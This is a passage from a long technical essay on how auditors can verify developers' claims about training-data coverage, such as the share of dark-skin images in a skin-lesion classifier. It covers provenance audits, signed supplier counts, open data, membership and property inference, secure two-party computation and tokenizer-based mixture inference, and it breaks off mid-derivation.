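A licence takes one line to record and has legal consequences. If people still omit it or get it wrong this often, an auditor has little reason to rely on an unsigned count of skin types, which takes far more work to produce.

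Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, extended the audit to 3,916 datasets and traced each through its repackaged versions to the original sources. Only 25% of the text datasets had a licence that ruled out commercial use, but 99.8% of the text carried such a restriction from at least one source. For speech, the figures were 33% of datasets and 78% of content, and for video, 32% and 99%. People had left the restrictions out of the records as they merged and republished the data. Notes about which patients a dataset includes could be lost in the same way.

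The datasets cover 608 languages, and the number has grown every year, but the data remain concentrated. Longpre and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country or language has an equal share and approaches 1 when one has nearly everything. The coefficient for the home countries of the organisations that created the datasets was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video, with no significant improvement since 2013. Organisations from Africa and South America supplied less than 0.2% of the content in each medium. Among the language measures, only the spread of text across language families improved. The geographic figures are based on where organisations have their headquarters, so recordings that an American university made in Ghana would count as American.

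Mahari and colleagues had earlier scored how well the text datasets serve each country $k$:

$$S_k = \sum_l p_{kl}\, n_l,$$

where $p_{kl}$ is the share of the country's people who speak language $l$ and $n_l$ is the number of datasets that contain it. English-speaking and western European countries scored highest. A dataset with one sentence of Swahili raises Kenya's score as much as one with a million, so the score measures presence and not amount.

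When records of origin are missing, outsiders can try to infer the origins from the data. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) did this for five large public collections of captioned images and found that the top three countries supplied 27% to 38% of the material that could be matched to a country. In one collection Iceland came first, with 10.2%, just ahead of the United States. Iceland has about 400,000 inhabitants, so the result probably reflects the source websites more than the people in the pictures. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of the countries that language datasets represent, handles weak evidence more cautiously. Its compilers deleted country labels that the records did not support and separately listed those with plausible but indirect support. An auditor could mark skin types as recorded, inferred or unknown in the same way.

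### Who signs, and who is liable?

Liability depends on the country and the contract, but English and American law are broadly similar. The developer is responsible for its own statements. A customer who relied on a false statement may be able to sue for misrepresentation or breach of contract, and a consumer-protection agency can act against misleading advertising. Either would have to show that the claim was false, which is much easier if the developer said "at least 15% of the images" than if it called the data "representative".

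A hospital's signed statement is better evidence because the hospital saw the patients, though it may have a reason to exaggerate, for instance if the developer pays extra for images of dark skin. If the statement is wrong, the hospital is normally liable to the developer, up to any limit in their contract. But the developer has little reason to sue over an error that makes its data look better, and the auditor usually has no contract under which to sue. The auditor should therefore ask the hospital to address its statement to the auditor or the regulator, so that the hospital is accountable to them too.

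An independent accountant or certifier can check both the developer's records and the hospital's. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard, an accountant gives one of two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is a positive opinion that the claim is correct in all important respects. Limited assurance means that a smaller set of checks found nothing to suggest otherwise. The developer remains responsible for the claim. The accountant is liable for careless work, but chiefly to the client. In the Caparo case of 1990, Britain's highest court held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who had relied on the audited accounts when buying shares. A clinic that buys the classifier could likewise be unable to hold the accountant liable, unless the accountant has agreed that the clinic may rely on the report.

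### Ten hospitals' signed counts

Suppose ten hospitals supplied the classifier's images, and each signs a statement of how many patients of each skin type it included. The statements add up to 21,000 patients, of whom 3,150, or 15%, have skin of type V or VI. The developer's claim is about images, so these patient counts do not confirm it. If the dark-skinned patients had seven images each and the others about 22, only 5% of the images would show dark skin. The total also counts twice anyone who attended two of the hospitals, and the auditor cannot correct this without a way to match patients across hospitals.

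The auditor therefore asks the hospitals to count images as well. They sign for 420,000, of which 63,000 show dark skin, again 15%. The developer then removed 20,000 images as blurred or badly lit and trained on the other 400,000. If suppliers sign for $N$ images, $D$ of them of dark skin, and the developer removes $r$, the remaining share $q$ must satisfy

$$\frac{\max(0,\,D-r)}{N-r}\;\le\; q\;\le\;\frac{\min(D,\,N-r)}{N-r}.$$

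Here that gives a range of 10.75% to 15.75%. The claim is true only if the developer removed no more than 3,000 images of dark skin. An automatic quality filter could easily remove more. One tuned on pale skin might reject 10% of the dark-skin images as too dim and just under 4% of the others, leaving 56,700 dark-skin images, or 14.2% of the images that remain. The auditor needs counts by skin type before and after each processing step, which the hospitals cannot supply.

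Signed counts are better at exposing a false claim than at confirming a true one, because they limit how many genuine images there can be. If a developer pads 20,000 images of dark skin with 47,000 copies, the auditor can see that the list contains 67,000 such images but the hospitals signed for only 20,000. Adding software-generated images would create the same kind of surplus.

Developers also have legitimate reasons to repeat images. A developer with 20,000 dark-skin images and 380,000 others could use each dark-skin image 3.35 times as often as each of the others, so that dark skin makes up 15% of what the model sees in training. This can help the model, but it adds no patients. The developer's record should give the number of patients, the number of different images and how often training used each image.

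If the hospitals sign manifests as well as totals, the auditor can use hashes to check that a sampled image belongs to a hospital's delivery. Resizing or cropping an image changes its hash, so the developer would have to keep the originals. The hospitals should state how they determined skin type, since a clinician's note from an examination is better evidence than a guess from a photograph. Guo and colleagues point out that in federated learning, a hospital might train on only some of the patient data it promised, to save money.

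An accountant with access to both the developer's and the hospitals' records can find forgeries by tracing images in the training set back to the hospitals' medical records, and omissions by looking for images the hospitals delivered in the declared training set. If the developer had declared only 130,000 of its 400,000 images and the accountant picked ten of the delivered images at random, the chance of finding all ten in the declared set would be about one in 76,000. The check for omissions works only for suppliers the accountant knows about, because images from an undisclosed eleventh hospital would not appear in the other ten's files.

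### What open data let anyone check

If a developer publishes its data and code, outsiders don't have to rely on most of these signatures. heise's *Apertus tested* counts Apertus, OLMo and SmolLM among the few language models whose developers publish everything. Apertus comes from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that AI Singapore based one version of its own model on Apertus partly because it could find out exactly what the training data were.

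In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) state that the first version's main training data contain 1,811 languages and are about 40% non-English. They name the source datasets and publish the code that filters them. Readers can quickly check the 40% figure against the mixture for the first stage of training, where multilingual web text accounts for 3,557 billion of 8,641 billion tokens, or 41%.

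The figure of 1,811 is the number of languages in FineWeb-2, a public collection of web pages. The developers used only part of that collection, so their models may have trained on fewer languages. For the first stage's mixture, they kept the best-rated third of the pages in 20 widely used languages and a random third in the others. A language with five pages would have about a 14% chance of losing them all. The larger model's first stage also used only 5,000 billion of the mixture's 8,641 billion tokens, so many pages in the mixture were not used at that point.

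Other steps changed the proportions too. The developers removed websites that had opted out of AI training, which cut the English text by about 8% and the rest by 4%. They also dropped the 5% of pages with the highest toxicity scores in nine languages, used some computer code twice in the last stage and added some synthetic text. Anyone with enough storage can repeat these steps for Apertus and count what is left in each language, whereas outsiders would know about such steps in a closed model only if its developer mentioned them. An auditor could then replace "1,811 languages" with the number that reach a stated minimum, which would probably be much lower. The developers had data in only 149 languages for the later training that teaches the model to follow instructions.

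Open data can still carry wrong labels. FineWeb-2 used software to identify the language of each page, and the pages wrongly labeled as a rare language can outnumber those labeled correctly. An outsider could discover this without the developer's permission by asking a speaker of the language to read a hundred pages. It is harder to find out whether native speakers or translation software wrote the pages, since most web pages do not include that information.

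It is also hard to show that the published data produced the published model. Training Apertus took up to 4,096 graphics processors, so few outsiders could repeat it. But the developers released intermediate checkpoints, which would let an auditor repeat the training between two of them. The auditor would have to start again for each version. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) announces a model that also understands images and audio, and a count of the languages in web text is not evidence about the voices in the recordings used to train it.

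The developer can't publish the skin-lesion images because of patient privacy, but it could still publish everything else about how it built the dataset, including the list of hospitals, the filtering code and the number of images of each skin type left after each step.

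## Can the finished model show whether certain records were used?

An auditor with no access to the training data, the training logs or the suppliers' files may still be able to query the finished model. A model usually does slightly better on its training records than on similar records it has never processed. Membership inference uses this difference to judge whether a given record was in the training data. (The memorisation test on checkpoints relies on the same effect, but it needs copies of the model saved during training.)

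Suppose one of the hospitals wants to know whether the developer of the skin-lesion classifier used the hospital's photographs. The simplest test is to submit a photograph with a known diagnosis and note the probability $p$ the classifier gives to that diagnosis. The loss is $-\log p$, and the hospital counts the photograph as used if the loss is below some cut-off. For a language model, the equivalent is the average log-probability of the tokens in a document.

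This test tends to mistake easy records for used ones, because any decent classifier gives a low loss to an obvious melanoma. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, correct for difficulty with reference models:

1. The tester trains many models of the same type on random halves of a large dataset, so that half of them train on the photograph in question and half do not.
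2. For each model, the tester calculates $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which roughly follows a normal distribution, and works out the mean and variance for each half.
3. The tester queries the developer's model and compares how well its own $\phi$ fits the two distributions:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal N(\phi;\ \mu_{in},\sigma^2_{in})}{\mathcal N(\phi;\ \mu_{out},\sigma^2_{out})}.$$

A high ratio suggests that the developer used the photograph.

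### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier on 25,000 small photographs of everyday objects and animals and kept another 25,000 aside. The simple loss test was right about whether a photograph had been used in training about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the test should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time.

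For this reason, researchers now prefer to report the true-positive rate (the share of used records that a test catches) at a low false-positive rate (the share of unused records that it wrongly flags). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss test caught almost none of the training photographs, while the method with reference models caught 8.4%. Most of this improvement was hidden in the overall accuracy, which was only 63.8% for the method with reference models.

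The loss test was much better at finding unused photographs. It was right about every photograph in the 1% with the highest loss, because the classifier labelled all its training photographs correctly and made mistakes only on new ones. An auditor could use this to catch the developer that padded its folder with 50,000 images it never trained on. If the skin-lesion classifier also diagnosed all its training images correctly and misdiagnosed 10% of new ones, a random sample of 1,000 images from the folder would contain about 11 misdiagnosed images, while a sample from an unpadded folder would contain none. This shortcut fails if the classifier misdiagnoses some of its training images, as many classifiers do.

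### A coin-flip experiment on OLMo 2

Tests of whether a language model was trained on certain documents are hard to evaluate, because researchers usually collect the used and unused documents after training, for example by taking them from before and after the date the developer stopped gathering data. The two sets then differ in topic and style, so a test can tell them apart without detecting any effect of training.

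Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem by choosing the documents themselves. The team, from KTH in Stockholm, repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. This stage covers 50 billion tokens and follows the main training on 4 trillion. The Allen Institute for AI had released the data and the seed that sets their order, so the team could use the same data in the same order, apart from its own insertions.

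The researchers put together 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly research papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They matched the two documents in each pair by source, length and how difficult they were for the starting model. They then inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, into the training data and left out the other. The inserted documents replaced 0.135% of the tokens. For comparison, they used the institute's own model from the same stage, which had trained on the same data except for the insertions.

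If $L(d)$ is the average log-probability per token of document $d$, its gain is

$$\tau(d) = L_{treated}(d) - L_{twin}(d).$$

The effect of training on a document is the inserted document's gain minus its partner's gain, averaged over all pairs. The main results come from 4,832 pairs. In each pair, one document was inserted once, and a search of the model's earlier training data had found no overlap of 40 words or more with either document.

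A single exposure made each token about 2.2% more probable on average, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen used document scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one, was 0.767, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect test. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents. The effect varied too much between documents for any cut-off to separate the two groups cleanly, with an average of 0.0221 and a standard deviation of 0.0309.

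How far anyone can trust a hit also depends on how common used documents are among those tested. If their share is $\pi$, the proportion of hits that are correct is

$$\frac{TPR\cdot\pi}{TPR\cdot\pi + FPR\,(1-\pi)}.$$

With the rates above, 79% of hits are correct if half the documents were used, 17% if 5% were, and 0.8% if one in 500 was.

Short, formulaic texts were easier to detect. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each type of document, the test detected 52% of the StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of the full-length arXiv papers. The overall rate was 16.5%, which rose to 31.4% when they adjusted each score for the noise in that document. With a single cut-off for all types, the same adjustment raised the overall rate from 3.8% to 8.8%.

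These results came from tests that used a twin model, which outsiders would not normally have. Without any reference model, the best test reached an AUC of 0.566 and caught 1.6% of the inserted documents, barely more than the 1% of unused documents it wrongly flagged.

An earlier, larger study also found weak signals. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to a billion parameters and used 128 reference models for each test. For models trained for one pass over the amount of text considered optimal for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For many documents, the test's result could change with the random order of the training data.

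### Collections are easier to test than single documents

An auditor of coverage rarely needs to know about one particular document. Averaging over many pairs cancels much of the variation between documents, so a collection is far easier to test. The number of pairs needed is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.84}{d}\right)^2,$$

where $d$ is the average effect divided by its standard deviation. The two numbers on top set the false-positive rate at 5% and the chance of detecting real use (the power) at 80%. In the OLMo experiment $d$ was 0.71, so 13 pairs were enough.

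The researchers repeated the calculation with two reference models that an outsider might have. One came from another official run of the same stage, which used the same data in a different order. This model stands in for one that an auditor retrains from a published recipe. The other was the published checkpoint from just before the stage began.

| Reference model | AUC | Used documents caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed for a collection |
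|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Retrained model | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Published checkpoint | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |

A retrained model is therefore almost as good as the twin, at least if the auditor can reproduce the mixture of training data. The institute's second run reproduced it exactly.

Repetition makes detection easier. The average effect on arXiv papers grew in proportion to the number of times they appeared in the training data, up to 32. At a 1% false positive rate, the test detected 6% of papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition. Hayes and colleagues saw the AUC for one model rise from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. Developers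 of image classifiers typically make many passes through their data, so their training images should be easier to detect than text that a language model processed once.

Fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset can also leave strong evidence of which texts were used. On a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the method in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) identified 66.3% of the fine-tuning texts while wrongly flagging 1% of texts that weren't used.

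Banaei and colleagues then put the treated model and its twin through the official instruction-following training, and 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell to 0.697, so an audit of the released model would need more pairs, but it would still work.

### Why a high score is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that such tests are unsuitable as evidence against a commercial developer. A high score is convincing only if it would be unlikely for a model that never trained on the record. For a record $x$, the false-positive rate is

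$$FPR = \Pr_{f\sim Train(D_0)}\big[T(f,x)\in S\big],$$

where $D_0$ is the developer's training data without $x$, $f$ is a model trained on $D_0$, $T$ is the score, and $S$ is the range of scores that count as evidence. To measure this rate, someone would have to train many models on $D_0$ and see how often they gave $x$ such a score. An outsider doesn't have $D_0$ and, for a large model, couldn't afford the computing.

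Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from other records, but Zhang and colleagues object to each approach. Texts written after the developer stopped collecting data are certainly unused, but they mention newer events, so the model may score older texts differently even if it never trained on them. Comparing texts from just before and just after that date reduces the difference, but it doesn't support conclusions about older texts, and the developer's stated date may be inaccurate.

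Another idea is to test whether the model assigns a higher probability to a published work than to drafts that the author kept private. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it would have trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia entries about him. Publishing a text changes what other people write, and the model may have learned from their writing rather than from the text itself.

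When a developer denies using a work in a copyright case, a test that wrongly detects the work in the training data harms the developer. In a coverage audit, the developer claims to have used the records, so the same error helps it and can lead the auditor to accept a false claim. Uncertainty about the test's result should therefore count against a developer that offers it as evidence for its own claim, even though that uncertainty would protect the developer in court.

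### Canaries, watermarks and extraction

The false-positive rate is easy to calculate if the owner of the data picks $x$ at random from a set $\mathcal X$ of equally likely alternatives before the developer collects it. The tester has the model score all the alternatives and counts $x$ as used if it ranks among the top $k$. If the developer did not train on $x$, and the choice of $x$ had no other influence on the model, then

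$$FPR \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal X|}.$$

For any model, at most $k$ of the alternatives can rank in its top $k$, so an alternative chosen at random, independently of the model, ranks there with probability at most $k/|\mathcal X|$. Outsiders can use this bound without retraining the model or knowing what else was in the data.

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that they consider sound:

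- **Random canaries.** The owner hides a meaningless random string in each text, where only software that copies web pages is likely to find it. With a nine-digit number there are a billion alternatives. If the model ranks the true one among its top 1,000, the chance of a false positive is at most one in a million.
- **Watermarks.** A secret key divides all words and word pieces into a green and a red list, and the owner uses software to write or reword the text with more green ones than usual. A model that trains on enough of this text will also favour green. In one example, a passage that should contain about 9 green tokens by chance contained 28, which has a probability of $7\times10^{-14}$. The trace is detectable when 5% of the training text carries the watermark, but few publishers supply that much of a large model's data.
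- **Extraction.** The tester gets the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. If there are very many plausible continuations, a model that had never processed the passage would almost never produce it.

Extraction works only if the model produces text or pictures. The skin-lesion classifier gives a diagnosis, so nobody can extract a photograph from it. Failing to extract a record also isn't evidence that the developer left it out. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that their test rated most likely to be training data, of which 713 were. The easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

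### When a hospital or the developer cooperates

The objection that the false-positive rate is unknown is much weaker if someone holds records back at random, as in the OLMo experiment. A hospital could do this without the developer's help. For example, it could group 26 patients with dark skin into 13 pairs with similar ages and diagnoses, then flip a coin for each pair to decide whose photographs to send to the developer. After training, the auditor would submit all the photographs to the classifier and note which patient in each pair gets the higher score.

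If the developer never trained on the photographs, the coin flips can't have affected the classifier, and the patient whose photographs the hospital sent will come out ahead in about half the pairs. The chance of this happening in ten or more of the 13 pairs is 4.6%, which the auditor can calculate without knowing anything about the rest of the training data. The "Harry Potter" problem doesn't arise as long as the photographs stay private. Thirteen pairs were enough for one language model, but an image classifier could need more or fewer. The hospital would also have to withhold some images of a group that may already be scarce in the data.

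A developer could instead set aside a random part of its own dataset. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, show how records that are known to be unused can limit the share of hits that are wrong. If $n$ such records come from the same source as the record under test, that record gets the value

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of unused records that look at least as familiar}}{1+n}.$$

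A record that looks more familiar to the model than all 999 unused records gets a p-value of 0.001. A further correction for the number of records tested keeps the expected share of hits that are false below a chosen level.

The guarantee does not strengthen a weak signal. Banaei and colleagues applied a similar procedure to a pool in which half the documents were used, and allowed 5% of the hits to be false. They identified none of the 4,832 inserted documents with the plain score, and 54 on average with the score adjusted for noise, with three false hits.

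A reference model from the developer would make the test more sensitive, but it also gives the developer a way to cheat. The developer could train the reference model to do badly on the photographs it claims to have used, so that its real model appears to have been trained on them by comparison. The auditor should therefore train the reference model or insist on one that the developer committed to before the coin flips. An old checkpoint would qualify, though the OLMo results suggest that it would require several times as many pairs. A poor reference model that hasn't been rigged makes real use harder to detect but doesn't raise the false-positive rate, because the coin flips still make the comparison fair.

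The developer should not receive the photographs that the hospital holds back, or it could train its real model to do badly on them. It could also run the 50,000 padding images through training once, just before release. They would then correctly count as used, although they had contributed little to the classifier.

### Near-copies and similar patients

Datasets often contain several versions of the same thing, such as a news story on many websites or a dozen photographs of one mole. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 200 news stories that existed in several similar versions. They trained language models on some versions and tested for one they had left out. A test designed to give 1% false positives wrongly flagged the missing version as training data 99.7% of the time. Even after the closest copies were removed from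 the training data, the less similar versions that remained still caused false hits.

If an image classifier was trained on slightly altered versions of a photograph, it can be very hard to tell whether the original was also in the training data. Liu and colleagues could hardly do so, with an AUC of 0.52. They could detect more reliably whether any of the altered versions had been used, with an AUC of 0.69.

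This is less of a drawback for an audit of coverage than in a copyright case. A claim about dark skin is more meaningful if it counts patients rather than photographs, and a test that responds to any photograph of a patient comes closer to counting patients. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's records also shifts a model's predictions on later records of the same patient, even when the patient's health has changed. A hospital may therefore be able to detect that a patient was in the training data from a photograph taken afterwards. The comparison patients must then be entirely absent from the data. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (2026), which tests classifiers trained on the skin-lesion collection HAM10000, takes a similar precaution by keeping all images of a lesion together in either the used or the unused set.

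The comparison records should also come from the same group as the records being tested. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests with few false positives overall wrongly flagged unused images far more often when those images closely resembled a used one. They recommend measuring the false-positive rate within the relevant subgroup, as forensic scientists do when calculating the chance that two people share a DNA profile. An auditor who tests photographs of dark skin should therefore measure false positives on unused photographs of dark skin.

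### How much was used?

A positive test on a collection shows only that the developer used some of the records. The padded folder would therefore also pass, even though the developer used just 20,000 of its 70,000 images of dark skin. Because the developer used only 29% of the images, the average effect is 29% as large, and the auditor needs about twelve times as many pairs to detect it. In the OLMo setting, that would be around 160 pairs instead of 13.

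The auditor could try to estimate the number by counting hits and correcting for errors, as with labelling software. Suppose the test catches 3.8% of used images and wrongly flags 1% of unused ones. A sample of 1,000 dark-skin images from the folder would produce about 18 hits, which is consistent with the developer having used anywhere from 0% to 58% of them. Testing all 70,000 images would narrow the range to a few percentage points on either side of 29%, but only if the auditor knew both error rates exactly. If the test really catches 5% of used images, the same hit rate would mean the developer used about 20% of the images.

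These rates may differ between groups. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, cites earlier work showing that the risk of detection is concentrated in a minority of patients, and that group size partly explains why some groups appear in that minority so often. Other work it cites links memorisation to how rare and distinctive a record is. If the classifier was trained on few images of dark skin, it might memorise them more strongly, and they would produce more hits per image than the others. An auditor who took the share of hits as the share of the data would then overstate the group's coverage.

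Even a perfect test would not verify the 15%. That figure also depends on how many images of pale skin the developer used, and the auditor cannot test images it doesn't have.

One finding from the OLMo experiment may be more useful for judging coverage. arXiv papers that the researchers never inserted also became more probable, by 0.0421 per token on the log scale. Inserting a paper once added only a further 0.0232. Uninserted papers probably gained because 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, so the model had trained on many similar papers. Uninserted Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and uninserted StackExchange posts 0.0066.

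This side effect can ruin a test of whether particular documents were used. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused arXiv papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as used in more than 99.9% of trials. But an auditor of coverage wants to know whether the model trained on plenty of material of a certain kind, and the gain on unseen papers reflects that. The gain does not yet measure how much material was used. Among the sources with fewer insertions, the gains did not follow the number of tokens inserted. The researchers could also isolate the gains only because they had a twin model that was identical except for the insertions.

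## Can the finished model show how large a share each group had?

Membership inference tests individual records, and an auditor who adds up the hits gets a poor estimate of a group's share. Property inference estimates the share directly. A classifier trained on few images of dark skin ends up with slightly different parameters from one trained on many, and an auditor can learn to recognise the difference by training models on data whose composition is known. For the skin-lesion classifier, the steps would be:

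1. The auditor collects images with known skin types and assembles many datasets from them, some with 5% dark skin, some with 10%, some with 15% and so on.
2. It trains a model on each dataset, copying the developer's method as closely as possible. Researchers call these shadow models.
3. It describes each shadow model by a list of numbers, such as its parameters or its answers to a fixed set of images.
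4. It trains a second classifier to predict the share of dark skin from those numbers.
5. It applies this classifier to the developer's model.

The idea began as an attack, a way to learn something about the data that the developer wanted to keep secret. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, credit Ateniese and colleagues with identifying the threat, in work from 2013 on two older kinds of model. *Lessons Learned* (2022), a study of defences, sets out Suri and Evans's own definition as a game. Both players know a distribution of records $\mathcal D$ and two functions, $G_0$ and $G_1$, that change it, for example to 5% and 15% dark skin. The developer picks $b\in\{0,1\}$ at random, draws a dataset from $G_b(\mathcal D)$ and trains a model on it. The attacker examines the model and names a value $\hat b$. Blind guessing is right half the time,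 so the attack works to the extent that

$$\Pr[\hat b = b] > \tfrac12.$$

The definition concerns the distribution from which the dataset was drawn, not the dataset itself. The difference hardly matters for 400,000 images, because random drawing moves the share by about 0.06 percentage points. For 1,000 images, it would move the share by about 1.1 points.

A high score in this game can be misleading. In an earlier paper, *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021), Suri and Evans reproduced two published results of 97% and 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell when they made sure that the attacker and the developer shared no records and that the datasets matched in size and mix of labels. The attack may have been detecting some difference between the datasets other than each group's share. An auditor runs the same risk if all its images of dark skin come from one hospital's camera.

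### Property inference as an audit

Duddu and colleagues adapted the attack into a check that a developer agrees to. They required that it reveal nothing else about the data to the auditor, make few errors, give the right result even if the developer cheats, and be practical to run. Cooperation helps because the developer can hand over the model's parameters. But the task is harder than choosing between two possible shares, because the auditor has to distinguish the claimed share from every other one.

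The researchers tested the method on the share of women in hand X-rays, the shares of women and of white people in census records, and the average number of links per paper in a citation network. The models were small. For the X-rays, an existing network turned each image into a list of features, and the researchers trained only three layers on top. The second classifier used the parameters of the first trained layer, which Suri and Evans had found the most informative. Neurons in a layer have no natural order, so the researchers chose a type of classifier whose output doesn't depend on their order.

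Exact shares were hard to recognise, so Duddu and colleagues usually allowed a margin of 10 percentage points. A claim of 50% counted as true if the share was 40%, 50% or 60%, but at 0% and 100% only the exact share counted. The table gives the percentage of true claims that the test accepted when it also accepted 5% of false ones.

| Claimed share | Women, hand X-rays | Women, census | White people, census |
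|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | not tested | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 96% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 53% | 13% | 10% |
| 70% | 98% | 12% | 5% |
| 80% | 95% | 59% | 65% |
| 100% | not tested | 100% | 100% |

For claims that white people made up 70% of the data, the test accepted true claims no more often than false ones. If half of all claims are false, an accepted claim that women make up 50% of the data is true about 91% of the time for the X-rays, but only 72% of the time for the census data.

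Duddu and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that first-layer parameters are easier to tell apart at the extremes. In the census data, this may be because sex is one of the model's inputs. If every person in the data is male, that input never varies and the model can learn nothing from it, which leaves a clear trace in the parameters. Datasets with 40% and 70% women both contain plenty of men and women, so models learn much the same from either, and the remaining difference is probably small compared with the chance variation between training runs. A claimed share in the middle can also be either too high or too low.

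A dishonest developer could defeat the undefended test. Retraining the second classifier to resist this helped, but it still accepted up to 35% of manipulated models for some shares in the census data.

### Counting and retraining on data that nobody can read

The same study includes a slower check that avoids these errors. In secure two-party computation, two parties calculate a result from data that neither can read. The developer splits each number into two random-looking parts and sends them to two servers run by different companies. For example, if the arithmetic wraps around to 0 at a million, the developer could split a 1 that marks an image as showing dark skin into 374,218 and 625,783, because their sum of 1,000,001 wraps around to 1. Neither part alone reveals anything about the original number. Each server adds up its parts for all the images, and adding the two totals gives the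 number of images that show dark skin.

The servers compare the share with the required one and then train a model on the same parts, so the developer can't switch datasets in between. The auditor receives a yes or no and the trained model. Counting moved only about 0.01 GB between the servers, because each server can add on its own. Training consists largely of multiplications, which require the servers to exchange messages. Even for these small models, it took roughly 18 to 35 minutes and moved 229 to 1,438 GB.

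This method works only if the servers follow the procedure and don't pool their parts. Without the servers, the developer would have to run the calculation with the auditor, and in this version, which takes little computation, the developer could reverse the final yes-or-no result. Laminator, by some of the same researchers, relies on a secure enclave instead. A developer could also give the servers a better dataset than the one it used, so the auditor sends the same inputs to the developer's model and the servers' model and checks that the answers agree.

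Retraining every model this way would take a lot of computation, so Duddu and colleagues propose a hybrid scheme, in two versions, that starts with property inference. Suppose 100 developers each claim that half of their hand X-rays show women, and 50 of them are lying.

With appeals, the auditor sets the test to accept 5% of false claims. The test accepts about 26 of the honest developers. The other 24 or so appeal, and the servers retrain their models and clear the developers. Dishonest developers have no reason to appeal. The scheme needs about 24 retrainings instead of 100, but it accepts two or three false claims.

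With spot checks, the auditor sets the test to reject only 5% of true claims. The auditor then accepts about 47 honest developers and 18 dishonest ones. Retraining a random half of those 65 models should catch about nine of the 18. For the same claim about women in the census data, the test would accept 77% of false claims at this setting, so the auditor would have to rely almost entirely on the spot checks to catch them.

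### Shares in the data of fine-tuned language models

An auditor can have a language model produce text and count what appears in it. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned three open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on conversations between patients and doctors. Female patients made up 30%, 50% or 70% of the data. They then prompted the models to produce new conversations and used GPT-4o to label each patient's sex.

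This worked well when the models had learned to produce both sides of the conversation. The estimates from Llama 3 were off by about one percentage point on average, and 500 generated texts were enough to get within two points. It worked badly when the models had learned only the doctor's replies. The estimates from Llama 1 were off by 37 points when the true share was 30%, 15 points at 50% and 1 point at 70%. Llama 1 already produced about 64% female patients before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning probably barely changed that share, and the good result at 70% was a coincidence.

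A second method did better on average in the difficult case. The researchers trained 35 or more shadow models with known shares and recorded how often words such as "female" and "ovaries" appeared in their output. For Llama 1, the error fell to about 11 points at a true share of 30% and 7 points at 50%, but rose from 1 point to 7 at 70%. But the auditor has to know which model the developer started from. When the researchers built the shadow models from a different starting model, the errors at 30% and 70% rose from about 7 points to 20.

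Estimates from generated text were also inaccurate for small shares. Conversations about childbirth made up 10.6% of another version of the data, and the estimates were off by 4.6 to 8 percentage points. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* that further training can also shift the share that a model's outputs suggest.

### Languages and sources in web-scale data

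Developers of general language models more often make claims about languages and types of text. One source of evidence is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Most developers build it by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text into one token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore reflects what was common in the sample. Many companies publish the tokenizer even for a closed model, so that customers can estimate their costs.

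Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked backwards from the merges to the mixture. If $m_t$ is the pair merged at step $t$, it must have been at least as frequent at that point as any other pair $p$:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,m_t} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,p}.$$

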